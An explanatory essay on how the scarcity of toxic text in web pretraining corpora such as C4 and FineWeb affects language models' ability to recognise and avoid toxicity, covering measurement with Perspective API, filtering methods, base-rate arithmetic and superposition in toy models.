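# How the scarcity of toxic text in web corpora affects what language models learn to avoid

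## Toxic text, rare classes and how a language model learns

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, most of it copied from the web. A small part of that text is toxic, which researchers use to mean rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit. The exact boundary differs between studies because each relies on its own annotators or on an automatic classifier. A model trained on toxic text can write more of it, sometimes in response to a harmless request. Developers therefore often delete toxic documents before training, which they call filtering. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a variant that cleans the text of the corpus while trying to preserve its meaning, and reports that the resulting models are much less toxic but write slightly less well.

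Removing toxic text from the training data is an obvious way to try to make a language model polite, but a model that has seen hardly any toxic text may have only a vague idea of what toxicity is. That could make it harder for developers to steer the model away from toxicity later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the strongest form of this argument, that including some toxic text in the training data can lead to a less toxic model. Whether that is plausible depends on how a model learns from text and what happens when one kind of text is rare.

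### Learning by prediction

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model reads the text in stretches. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Nobody needs to label the text as good or bad, and the model learns to predict an insult in the same way as a recipe.

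Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of an abusive forum post, a good base model writes a plausible second half, which will probably be abusive too. Developers then change the model's behaviour through post-training, which may use examples of good answers or comparisons between better and worse ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Few people now use a base model without post-training, so its toxicity matters less than the toxicity that remains afterwards. Detoxification is any method, at any stage, that aims to reduce toxic output.

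### Why rare text teaches little

If one document in a hundred is toxic, and the documents are similar in length, only about 1% of the predictions in pretraining involve toxic text. The other 99% train the model to predict other text, such as news stories, product pages and computer code.

Machine-learning practitioners call such a lopsided mixture class imbalance, and they usually illustrate it with a classifier. A program that sorts 10,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, can reach 99% accuracy by labelling every comment "non-toxic", without finding a single toxic one. Google's teaching material for developers gives a medical example, in which a classifier examines 100 tumours and finds only one of the nine malignant ones. Its accuracy is 91%, the same as that of a program that calls every tumour benign.

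Imbalance also affects how a model learns. Training algorithms work through examples in batches and adjust the model after each batch. Google's *Imbalanced datasets* gives the example of a collection of 200 sunflowers and 2 roses. With 20 flowers to a batch, most batches contain no rose (about 82% of them, at a rate of 1%). The same guide distinguishes between learning what each class looks like and learning how common it is. Ordinary training does not separate the two, which causes a problem when developers filter data. They delete toxic text because they want the model to treat it as improbable, but this also removes the material from which the model could have learned what toxic text looks like.

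The comparison with a classifier is limited because a language model's output is not one of two labels, and its batches are far larger than a batch of 20 flowers. Web corpora can also run to trillions of tokens, and 1% of one trillion is ten billion. One might therefore expect a model to train on enough toxic text even if it makes up only a small share of the corpus.

An experiment on factual knowledge gives some reason to doubt this. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied their share. A model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) learned almost nothing about the people described when the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, and it began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a share of 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after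 it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers' explanation is that a model of limited size uses its capacity where this most reduces its total prediction error, which may leave none for a rare subject.

These thresholds do not carry over to toxic text. The models were tiny by current standards, and Gu and colleagues found that larger models need a smaller share. A model also has to store the arbitrary facts in a biography one by one, whereas insults resemble each other, so it can probably learn their general pattern from much less data. Still, the experiment shows that halving a subject's share of the data can reduce what a model learns about it by far more than half.

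### Producing, recognising and avoiding

The labels "toxic" and "safe" cover three different abilities of a language model: producing toxic text, whether or not anyone asked for it; recognising toxic text, or telling it apart from other text; and avoiding toxic text when an instruction or later training calls for that. A model that rarely produces toxic text may still fail to recognise it, just as someone who has learned a foreign language only from polite textbooks will rarely swear in it but may repeat an insult without noticing.

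Li and colleagues found something similar in models with about a billion parameters. They trained one on filtered web text alone and another on 90% filtered web text and 10% posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abusive content. Both models continued sentence openings from the web, and a classifier rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. Without any instruction, the filtered-text model scored 31.15 and the 4chan model scored 46.08. When the researchers put a short instruction before each opening, asking for respectful, non-toxic text, the filtered-text model's score barely changed, to 31.00, but the 4chan model's score fell to 24.84.

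The model more prone to producing toxic text was therefore also better at avoiding it when instructed to. The difference was smaller on a second set of openings, where the instruction also lowered the clean model's score, from 41.40 to 32.12, and the 4chan model ended only slightly lower, at 29.07. Models trained on more toxic data also recognized toxic text better, though this alone does not prove that they avoided it better for that reason.

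A language model can avoid some toxic text without recognizing it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) prevented GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from writing any word on a list of slurs and profanities. They gave it harmless openings and let it continue each one 25 times. Without the list, 48% of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. With it, 43% did, because much toxic language contains none of the listed words.

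### Directions, probes and steering

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether it has a usable concept of toxicity. As the model processes a sentence, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations. We can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Texts that share a property often lie towards the same side of that space, and the property's direction points towards that side. If toxicity has a clear direction, toxic sentences lie much farther along it than neutral ones.

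A probe tests for this. Researchers run human-labelled sentences through the model and record the activations. They then fit a simple classifier to the activations and test it on sentences it has not seen. Li and colleagues did this with 8,960 labelled statements, using four fifths to fit their probes and the rest to test them. They fitted a separate probe for each of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. A high score means that the information is present and easy to read, but it does not show that the model uses it when it writes.

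Steering uses the same direction to change behaviour, shifting the model's activations slightly away from the toxic side at each step of text generation, without retraining. A stronger shift removes more toxicity but tends to damage the rest of the text. The damage depends partly on how much the toxicity direction overlaps with the directions for other concepts, because steering then changes those concepts too. Some directions overlap because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Researchers usually check for damage by measuring how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text (its cross-entropy loss). If rare concepts have less distinct directions, a model with little exposure to toxic text would be harder to steer without side effects.

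### How researchers measure toxicity

All of these comparisons need a way to decide what is toxic, and no team can read millions of documents. Most teams have used Perspective API, an online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers often count a text as toxic when its score exceeds 0.5.

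*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, which no real corpus resembles. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, but the true probability is much lower when toxic text is rare. If a score of 0.9 is accurate for an even mixture, the same score in a corpus with 1% toxic text would mean a probability of only about 8%, with everything else equal.

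Perspective API also scores each text without its context, and Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence of the resulting errors. The service flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and an early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. It processes only the first 501 characters of a text, which is a serious limit for scoring whole web pages. Some developers have used it both to filter a corpus and to evaluate the resulting model. Such an evaluation can't detect the filter's mistakes because it shares them.

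Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts dataset to test whether language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. The model continues it, usually 25 times, and a classifier called Perspective API scores the continuations for toxicity. The researchers chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so toxic text makes up a far larger share of the dataset than of the web, and the dataset cannot be used to estimate how common such text is. Perspective API was also used to select the sentences, so its errors affect both the prompts and the scores. Three of the researchers compared its ratings with their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of a sample of web documents but on only 80% of texts by GPT-2.

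The grading has also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same prompts in February 2023, and the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Jigsaw had retrained its classifier in the meantime. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone rescores the original texts.

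*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers implicit hostility that word lists miss. The team showed example sentences to OpenAI's GPT-3 and had it write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half of them hateful and half benign. About 98% contain no profanity or slurs. Researchers use the statements to test whether models recognise hateful text, and as prompts to see what a model writes next. The dataset offers little evidence about threats, general rudeness or hostility to other groups. Its labels are also rough, because they record the kind of examples GPT-3 was shown, not whether its output was toxic. In a sample from the ordinary generation method, annotators judged 95.2% of the statements from benign prompts to be benign, but only 67.7% of those from toxic prompts to be toxic. In *(De)ToxiGen* (2022), a Microsoft Research blog post about the project, the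 team reports that it had trouble labelling many of the statements itself.

Perspective API detects this material poorly. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, against 20.9% in Civil Comments, a collection of longer and more explicit comments. Part of the problem is the cut-off for "toxic", since Perspective's scores rank hateful statements above benign ones fairly well even when the hateful ones fall below it. Many studies nevertheless give a model ToxiGen prompts and then grade its answers with Perspective API, as Li and colleagues did. A low score in such a test may mean that the model is harmless or just that it expresses hostility more politely.

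Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw accepted requests for new access only until February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that others can compare new classifiers with it. They see no adequate replacement yet. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Newer tools such as Llama Guard let each user write a definition into the prompt, which makes studies hard to compare. Much of the published evidence relies on Perspective API, but from January 2027 researchers will be unable to use it to score new models' output.

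## How much toxic text web corpora contain, and of what kinds

Perspective API has also been the main tool for estimating how much toxic text language models are trained on. Gehman and colleagues ran it on the roughly 8 million web documents that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and 4.3% of them scored 0.5 or higher. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of the same corpus, the share was 2.1%. Both collections came from links that Reddit users had posted. The higher share in GPT-2's data is surprising, since OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities. An earlier estimate put abusive content at between 0.1% and 3% of the internet as a whole, so neither corpus was far outside that range.

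Many newer corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google's C4 and the more recent FineWeb are cleaned selections from it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to sort them into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a news report on a riot. A toxic page promotes the harm or is an instance of it. The shares of toxic pages were as follows.

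| Corpus | Hate and violence | Ideological harm | Sexual | Illegal activity | Self-inflicted harm | Any category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

The last column counts all toxic pages, and each of the others counts a single category. The categories add up to more than the total because a page can belong to several. The definition of toxic is unusually wide and includes health misinformation, guides to fraud and encouragement of extreme dieting, all of which can be politely worded. Hate, violence and sexual content are closer to what other researchers call toxic, and together they make up at most about 2.4% of pages in Common Crawl, 0.8% in C4 and 1.2% in FineWeb.

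Mendu and colleagues compared GPT-4 Omni's labels with those of two experts on 491 pages. Of the pages the model labelled toxic, 87% were toxic, and it found 79% of all the toxic pages. For hate and violence it found only 61%, so the figures in that column are especially uncertain.

### Why estimates for C4 range from 0.01% to 24%

Three other teams have measured toxic text in C4, with very different results. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021) and Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) used Perspective API. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (*What's in My Big Data?*, 2023) used a word list and, separately, a small classifier.

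| Study | Version of C4 | What counts as toxic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | Standard | At least one word from a list of offensive terms | 0.01% of documents |
| Welbl and colleagues | Standard | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 0.6% of documents |
| Mendu and colleagues | Sample of 1 million pages | GPT-4 Omni's judgement, wide definition | 2.1% of pages |
| Elazar and colleagues | Standard | At least one sentence flagged by a classifier | 5.75% of documents |
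| Longpre and colleagues | Without the word-list filter | Perspective score above 0.5 | 24% of training data |

The lowest figure, for C4, reflects how the dataset was filtered. When Google built C4, it deleted every document that contained any word from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Elazar and colleagues searched the remaining documents with a similar list, so they were bound to find little. Their result shows that the two lists overlap, but it is poor evidence that C4 is free of toxic text. Their own classifier flagged several hundred times as many documents as their word list did.

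That classifier probably overstates the amount, though, because it judged each sentence separately and the team counted a whole document as toxic if even one sentence was flagged. A C4 document averages about 420 tokens, or perhaps 20 sentences. If flags fall at random, the classifier needs to flag only about 0.3% of sentences to mark 5.75% of documents as toxic. Longer documents are more likely to contain a flagged sentence. In S2ORC, a collection of academic papers averaging over 5,000 tokens, the same classifier marked 10.5% of documents as toxic, nearly twice the share in C4, even though flagged sentences were only about a seventh as common. The word list has the same weakness, and it matched 16.6% of the papers.

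Estimates of how much of OpenWebText is toxic vary with the method. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API and found that 2.1% of documents were toxic. Elazar and colleagues got 16.5% with their classifier and 13.8% with their word list.

Longpre and colleagues' 24% is harder to account for. They used C4 without its bad-word filter, so their version still contained the documents that Google had deleted. This must explain some of the gap between their figure and Welbl and colleagues' 0.6%, but hardly all of it. If 24% of documents were toxic before the filter and 0.6% afterwards, the word list would have caught about 98% of the toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues' test of the same list on GPT-2 showed that word lists don't work that well.

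Document length may affect these estimates. Longpre and colleagues report the percentage of training data that a filter removes, and they found that toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average. If their percentage refers to the amount of text, 24% of the text would be only about 10% of the documents. How a team submits long pages to Perspective API could also matter. Mendu and colleagues tested it on web pages by splitting each page into 500-character pieces and keeping the highest score, which will probably flag more pages than a single score for the whole page would. Jigsaw's retraining of the classifier may also have shifted the scores.

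The amount of text counted as toxic also depends on the threshold. Using the same scores, Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of the data at a threshold of 0.3, 14% at 0.7, 5% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.95. As Welbl and colleagues point out, Perspective API scores estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, not how offensive it is. A mild insult that everyone would recognise can therefore score higher than a vicious but ambiguous one.

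Toxic text has no agreed definition, so none of these figures is the true share. For cleaned English web text, 0.6% to 4% of documents seems a reasonable working range.

### From percentages to tokens

If a developer trains a small model on 20 billion tokens and 0.6% of them are toxic, the model trains on 120 million toxic tokens, or one for every 166 others. At 4%, it trains on 800 million, or one for every 24. Even the smaller amount is equivalent to roughly 900 novels of 100,000 words each. In a corpus of 2.7 trillion tokens, the size of the English web corpus mC4-en, a 0.6% share would be 16 billion toxic tokens, still one for every 166 others.

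This conversion treats a share of documents as a share of tokens, which is safe only if toxic documents are of average length and toxic throughout, and neither is likely. If toxic documents are 2.5 times as long as the average, 0.6% of documents make up 1.5% of the text, and the 120 million tokens become 300 million. But much of a toxic document may be harmless. Elazar and colleagues' classifier flagged 5.75% of C4's documents, which the same conversion would turn into more than a billion tokens in a corpus of 20 billion. If it flagged only about 0.3% of the sentences, the flagged sentences come to about 60 million tokens, half the 120 million estimated from 0.6% of documents.

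### What kinds of toxic text there are

A corpus can contain a lot of toxic text but little variety in it. By most definitions, 800 million tokens of advertisements for pornography is a lot of toxic text, but a model trained on it learns little from it about threats, bullying or racism.

Most toxic pages in raw web text are sexual. In Mendu and colleagues' sample of Common Crawl, 4.1% of pages were toxic, including 2.2% with sexual content. They also report that explicit pornography makes up 78% of Common Crawl's toxic content, but this cannot be right for all toxic pages and probably refers to the sexual ones alone. In C4 and FineWeb, only about a quarter of toxic pages are sexual, and about half of these are milder pages that describe people suggestively.

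Hateful and violent pages make up only 0.2% to 0.3% of each corpus, or about one page in 300 to 500. In a corpus of 20 billion tokens, that would be 40 to 60 million tokens if the pages were of average length. For a developer who wants a model to recognise racist abuse, this share is more relevant than the share of all toxic text, which is about 7 to 20 times as high.

Perspective API gives different results because it scores several kinds of toxicity separately. Gehman and colleagues found that 5.5% of documents in OpenWebText scored at least 0.5 as threats and 5.5% as attacks on someone's identity, though the two groups may overlap. Insults made up 3.3%, sexual content 3.1% and profanity 2.5%. All of these figures are higher than the 2.1% of documents that scored as toxic overall, so a document can apparently count as a threat without counting as toxic. The most common sources in OpenWebText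 are mostly news sites, and their reports of wars and crimes may explain some of the threats. In GPT-2's training data, all the categories fell between 4.1% and 5.0%.

Toxic text also clusters in particular places. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3%, came from links posted in communities that Reddit had banned or had quarantined by restricting access to them. These documents were more often toxic than the rest. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared in r/The_Donald, a quarantined political community, and 4,000 shared in r/WhiteRights, a banned white nationalist one. News sites rated lower for factual accuracy also tended to have a higher proportion of toxic articles, although the correlation between accuracy and toxicity was moderate (−0.35).

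Books are a less obvious source of toxic text. Gehman and colleagues sampled 100,000 sentences from BooksCorpus, the collection of about 7,000 books on which OpenAI trained GPT-1, and found that 9.1% of the sentences were toxic. This figure is not comparable with the shares of documents above. Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most profane, toxic and sexually explicit part of the Pile, a corpus made up of 22 sources, and that they also scored well for quality. Abuse in a novel usually comes with a speaker, a victim and some reaction to it, whereas a forum post may contain only the insult. A developer who drops the books or blocks a few forums may remove most examples of one kind of toxicity while hardly changing the total.

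Word lists also narrow the range by removing the most explicit language. Elazar and colleagues searched for offensive terms that do not refer to a minority, mostly ordinary swear words and obscenities. OSCAR, a web corpus that was not filtered with a word list, contained 236 million, about one in every 2,000 tokens. C4, which was, contained 47 in 154 billion tokens. The gap was smaller for terms that can be offensive to minorities, which occurred about 19 times per million tokens in OSCAR and once per million in C4, or 158,000 times in total. A model trained only on C4 would therefore have seen some slurs but practically none of the most common swear words.

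The toxic text that remains after such a filter should more often be implicit, but nobody has a reliable count of it. Perspective API misses about three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, so estimates that use it leave out most implicit hostility. GPT-4 Omni can consider a page's intent, and its figures suggest that implicit hatred is scarce. If only 0.3% of pages in C4 are hateful or violent in any form, implicitly hateful pages cannot be much more common, even allowing for the 39% of hateful or violent pages that the model missed in the test. Some implicitly hateful pages may also be among those it classed as ideological harm, a category that includes biased narratives about social groups.

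Even less is known about toxic text in other languages. All ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined are in English, and Mendu and colleagues also studied only English. Many models are trained on little text in other languages. According to Longpre and colleagues, text that is neither English nor computer code makes up 4% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, 7% for GPT-3, 22% for Google's PaLM and 71% for BLOOM, which was designed to be multilingual. If 4% of a 20-billion-token corpus is in other languages, and 2% of that is toxic, those languages together have 16 million toxic tokens, and a single language might have a few hundred thousand.

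### How developers filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Three select text that developers consider good, by taking only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, pages that enough Reddit users have recommended, or documents that resemble a collection of high-quality text. The other five deal with harm more directly, through word lists, lists of banned web addresses, toxicity classifiers, human involvement in choosing the data, and internal safety policies that developers mention but don't explain.

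Filtering with a word list takes the least computation of any method. A program searches each document for the listed words and deletes any document, or sometimes just the sentence, that contains one. The program cannot distinguish an insult from a quotation, or pornography from sex education. It also misses hostility expressed in other words.

Some developers compile a list of banned websites, partly by hand, and skip every page on them without examining the text. The team behind the Falcon models filtered its RefinedWeb corpus this way. The method suits sites that are entirely pornographic or hateful, but it misses abusive comments on ordinary news sites and removes harmless pages on banned ones.

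A classifier scores each document or sentence, and the program deletes everything above a threshold chosen by the developer. The classifier can learn from whole phrases, so it can catch some abuse that a word list would miss, but it also learns the errors and prejudices in its training examples. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective API at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Only 0.6% of the corpus had scored 0.5 or more, so even at 0.2, Perspective API had rated about 96% of the deleted documents as more likely harmless than toxic.

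Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. They looked only at sentences that mentioned a known person, so their figures are not estimates for the web as a whole, but they show how little the filters agree. The list Google used for C4 mostly caught words about sex. A second list, which researchers had derived from a hate speech database, mostly caught terms for race and sexuality, and its five most frequent matches included the phrase "married to".

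The classifiers also disagreed. With a threshold of 0.8, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences. The classifier used for the Pile flagged 2,155, and the one used for Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 2,649. The Pile's classifier flagged nine tenths of the sentences that Perspective API did, but it agreed with only 36% of the choices made by Dolma's. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed largely different text.

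Quality filters can raise the share of toxic text in a corpus, so they are no substitute for toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to prefer text resembling Wikipedia. It kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the word lists or classifiers had flagged as toxic. A second filter, which preferred text resembling OpenWebText, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. The flagged share of the text therefore grew with both filters, by about a quarter with the second. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that highly toxic documents tend to score better for quality than documents with little toxicity. Quality filters are also much more common than toxicity filters. All 17 well-known models in their overview had some kind of quality filter, but only four had a toxicity filter.

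It is hard to tell how developers filter harmful content from training data today. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that many recent technical reports, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention such filtering. Others were vague, such as Google's report on its Gemma models, which mentioned "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but gave few further details. After about 2021 several teams published their filters and even their unfiltered data, but few still do. The public figures for C4 or FineWeb may therefore be a poor guide to the training data of the leading commercial models.

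### Why most of the deleted text may be harmless

When toxic text is rare, most of the documents that even an accurate filter deletes can be harmless. Suppose 2% of a corpus of 100,000 documents are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of the toxic documents but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It deletes 1,800 of the 2,000 toxic documents and 4,900 harmless ones, so only about 27% of the 6,700 deleted documents are toxic.

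The share of deleted documents that are toxic is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of all documents that are toxic, *d* is the share of toxic documents that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on *p*. If 0.6% of documents were toxic, only about 10% of those deleted by the same filter would be toxic. Reducing false alarms raises this share more than catching more toxic text does. In the original example, catching every toxic document would raise it only from 27% to 29%, but cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

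The same arithmetic can inflate estimates of how common toxic text is if they count every flagged document as toxic. The filter in the example flags 6.7% of the corpus, more than three times the true share. Some of the higher figures for C4 may be inflated in this way.

Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful text and found that most of the harmless pages it wrongly flagged reported hateful or violent acts without endorsing them. In C4, 2.8% of pages discuss hate and violence neutrally, about nine times the 0.3% that are hateful or violent themselves. A filter that confuses the two can delete much of the text in which people describe, explain and criticise abuse, and that text might be useful to a model that has to recognise abuse.

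Filters also remove mentions of some groups of people more often than others. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Google's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The classifiers also tended to remove more mentions of women. Among Western women, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, so part of the difference reflects the subject matter.

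The filter in the example misses 200 toxic documents, which make up 0.2% of the remaining 93,300. Harmless documents now outnumber toxic ones by about 466 to 1, up from 49 to 1 before filtering. The missed documents are also unlikely to be typical of toxic text. A filter that relies on slurs and obscenities will tend to miss implicit hostility, unusual spellings and languages that its designers did not consider, so the filtered corpus contains less toxic text and a different mix of it for a model to learn from.

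## How often a concept appears and how clearly a model represents it

Even a heavily filtered corpus can contain millions of tokens of toxic text. How much a model learns from them depends on how training turns examples into directions that represent concepts. One influential account suggests that models represent rare concepts less clearly. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, the account holds, so some concepts must share space, and those that most improve the model's predictions get the clearest directions. The best evidence for this comes from networks far smaller than any useful language model. Studies of larger models support part of the account, but they also suggest that a model can clearly represent a concept that doesn't make up a large share of the corpus.

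### How concepts share dimensions

Suppose a model has only one number to record the topic of a text. It could use the number for cooking and ignore football. It could also record both, with positive values for cooking and negative values for football. A text about both would then produce a value near zero, as would a text about neither. If each topic occurs independently in half of all texts, a quarter of the texts cause this confusion. If each occurs in 5% of texts, only one text in 400 does.

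Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in tiny networks. Each network received a list of numbers, one for each concept and most of them zero. It had to compress the list into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original. The shorter list can be treated as a point in space, where each concept has a direction. To reconstruct a concept, the network measures how far the point lies along that concept's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. Because of this cut-off, two concepts with opposite directions hardly interfere with each other unless both are present.

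Without the cut-off, the network's error is roughly

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

where *W*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with a length near 1 if the network represents the concept and 0 if it does not, and *I*ᵢ is the concept's importance. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more concepts. The right-hand sum, taken over pairs of different concepts, rises as their directions overlap. In this version it never pays to store more concepts than there are dimensions. With the cut-off it can pay, provided that the concepts are rare enough.

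Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

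Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from representing a concept, since superposition works only because most concepts are absent most of the time. Problems arise when one concept is rarer than the rest. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important concepts, each present 5% of the time, and made one of them progressively rarer. The directions for the other four moved closer to it and left it less room. When the rare concept was present about 2% of the time, making it about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution changed abruptly. The network stopped representing the rare concept and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

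Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found a weaker version of the same effect in larger toy networks, where a few concepts were common and most were rare, as with words in a language. They adjusted the training so that the networks represented nearly every concept. The most frequent concepts still received directions close to perpendicular to each other, and the less frequent ones overlapped more. The number of well-separated concepts was about half the square of the number of dimensions, or some 450 for 30 dimensions.

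Both studies used artificial data with concepts the researchers had defined in advance. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which of their findings would apply to real networks.

### Measuring overlap and its cost

To measure how much one concept overlaps with others, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is then the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The measure ignores the sign because a model that stores politeness as the exact opposite of toxicity can't change one without changing the other.

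If a model has more concepts than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, with *N* larger than *M*, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

a result known as the Welch bound. With 12 directions in 4 dimensions this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The bound limits the worst pair, and a single concept can do much better. One direction can be perpendicular to all the others if those crowd together in the remaining dimensions, so a clearer direction for one concept may come at the expense of the rest.

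Twelve directions in four dimensions cannot quite reach the bound of 0.43. Directions that meet the bound must all overlap equally, and as Liu and colleagues note, at most *M*(*M* + 1)/2 directions can do so, which is 10 in four dimensions. Twelve directions can still be arranged with no overlap above 0.5 if each runs through a pair of opposite corners of the 24-cell, a four-dimensional solid with 12 such pairs.

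The more the directions for two concepts overlap, the more steering against one disturbs the other. Suppose a developer pushes the activations 5 units away from toxicity, and the directions for toxicity and anger have a cosine of 0.8. The push also moves the activations 4 units away from anger, so the model might struggle to write an angry character in a story or summarise a complaint. With a cosine of 0.43, the same push would move them only about 2 units away from anger.

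A developer who knows which concept is at risk can steer along only the part of the toxicity direction that is perpendicular to that concept's direction. This protects anger in the example but requires a longer push. When the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, the push must be about 8.3 units long to move the activations 5 units along the toxicity direction. When the cosine is 0.43, it must be about 5.5 units long. The longer push can disturb other concepts that the developer did not think to check.

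### A toy model with one rare pattern

Li and colleagues tested whether scarce data leads to more entanglement by training small transformers, networks of the same type as large language models, on artificial sequences. The sequences came from three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for moving from one symbol to the next. All three used the same four symbols in different orders. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D, for example, and another A, C, B, D. A sequence can start with any of the four symbols, so each chain produces four distinct sequences. The researchers treated each of the 12 as a concept.

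The transformer had four layers. Its residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer and to which each layer adds its results, had only four dimensions, so twelve concepts had to share them. Li and colleagues cut the data from one chain to various percentages of the amount from the others, and trained ten models with different random starting values on each mixture. They then fitted probes to the activations to find each concept's direction.

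The scarce chain's concepts were the most entangled when it supplied the least data. As it supplied more data, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other concepts, about 0.8.

That average is far above the Welch bound and close to the average for twelve random directions in four dimensions, which is about 0.84. Even the concepts with plenty of data were therefore poorly separated, so the experiment is better evidence that scarcity increases overlap than that ample data separates concepts well. It also doesn't show whether the number of sequences from the scarce chain matters or their share of the total, because adding sequences raised both.

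### What the comparison with toxicity assumes

Li and colleagues suggest that in a model trained on a filtered corpus such as C4, the direction for toxicity may likewise overlap with the directions for unrelated but more common concepts. Extending the result from 12 symbol sequences to abuse written by people requires several assumptions.

A language model may not be as short of space as the toy model. Li and colleagues report that the billion-parameter models they later trained with text from 4chan have 1,024 dimensions. At that width the Welch bound is at most about 0.03, however many concepts there are, so a push of 5 units against toxicity need not move any other concept by more than a fraction of a unit. The bound can't be reached if there are too many concepts, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number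 of dimensions. A real model could therefore store a great many concepts with little overlap between any two. Small overlaps can still add up, and entanglement does not measure this because it is only the size of the largest overlap.

Liu and colleagues measured overlap in four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a concept and compared the vectors that the models use to choose the next token. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as they expected from their toy networks. This suggests that superposition happens in real models and that greater width reduces it. But models also have many concepts, including toxicity, that no single token expresses, and nobody knows how many.

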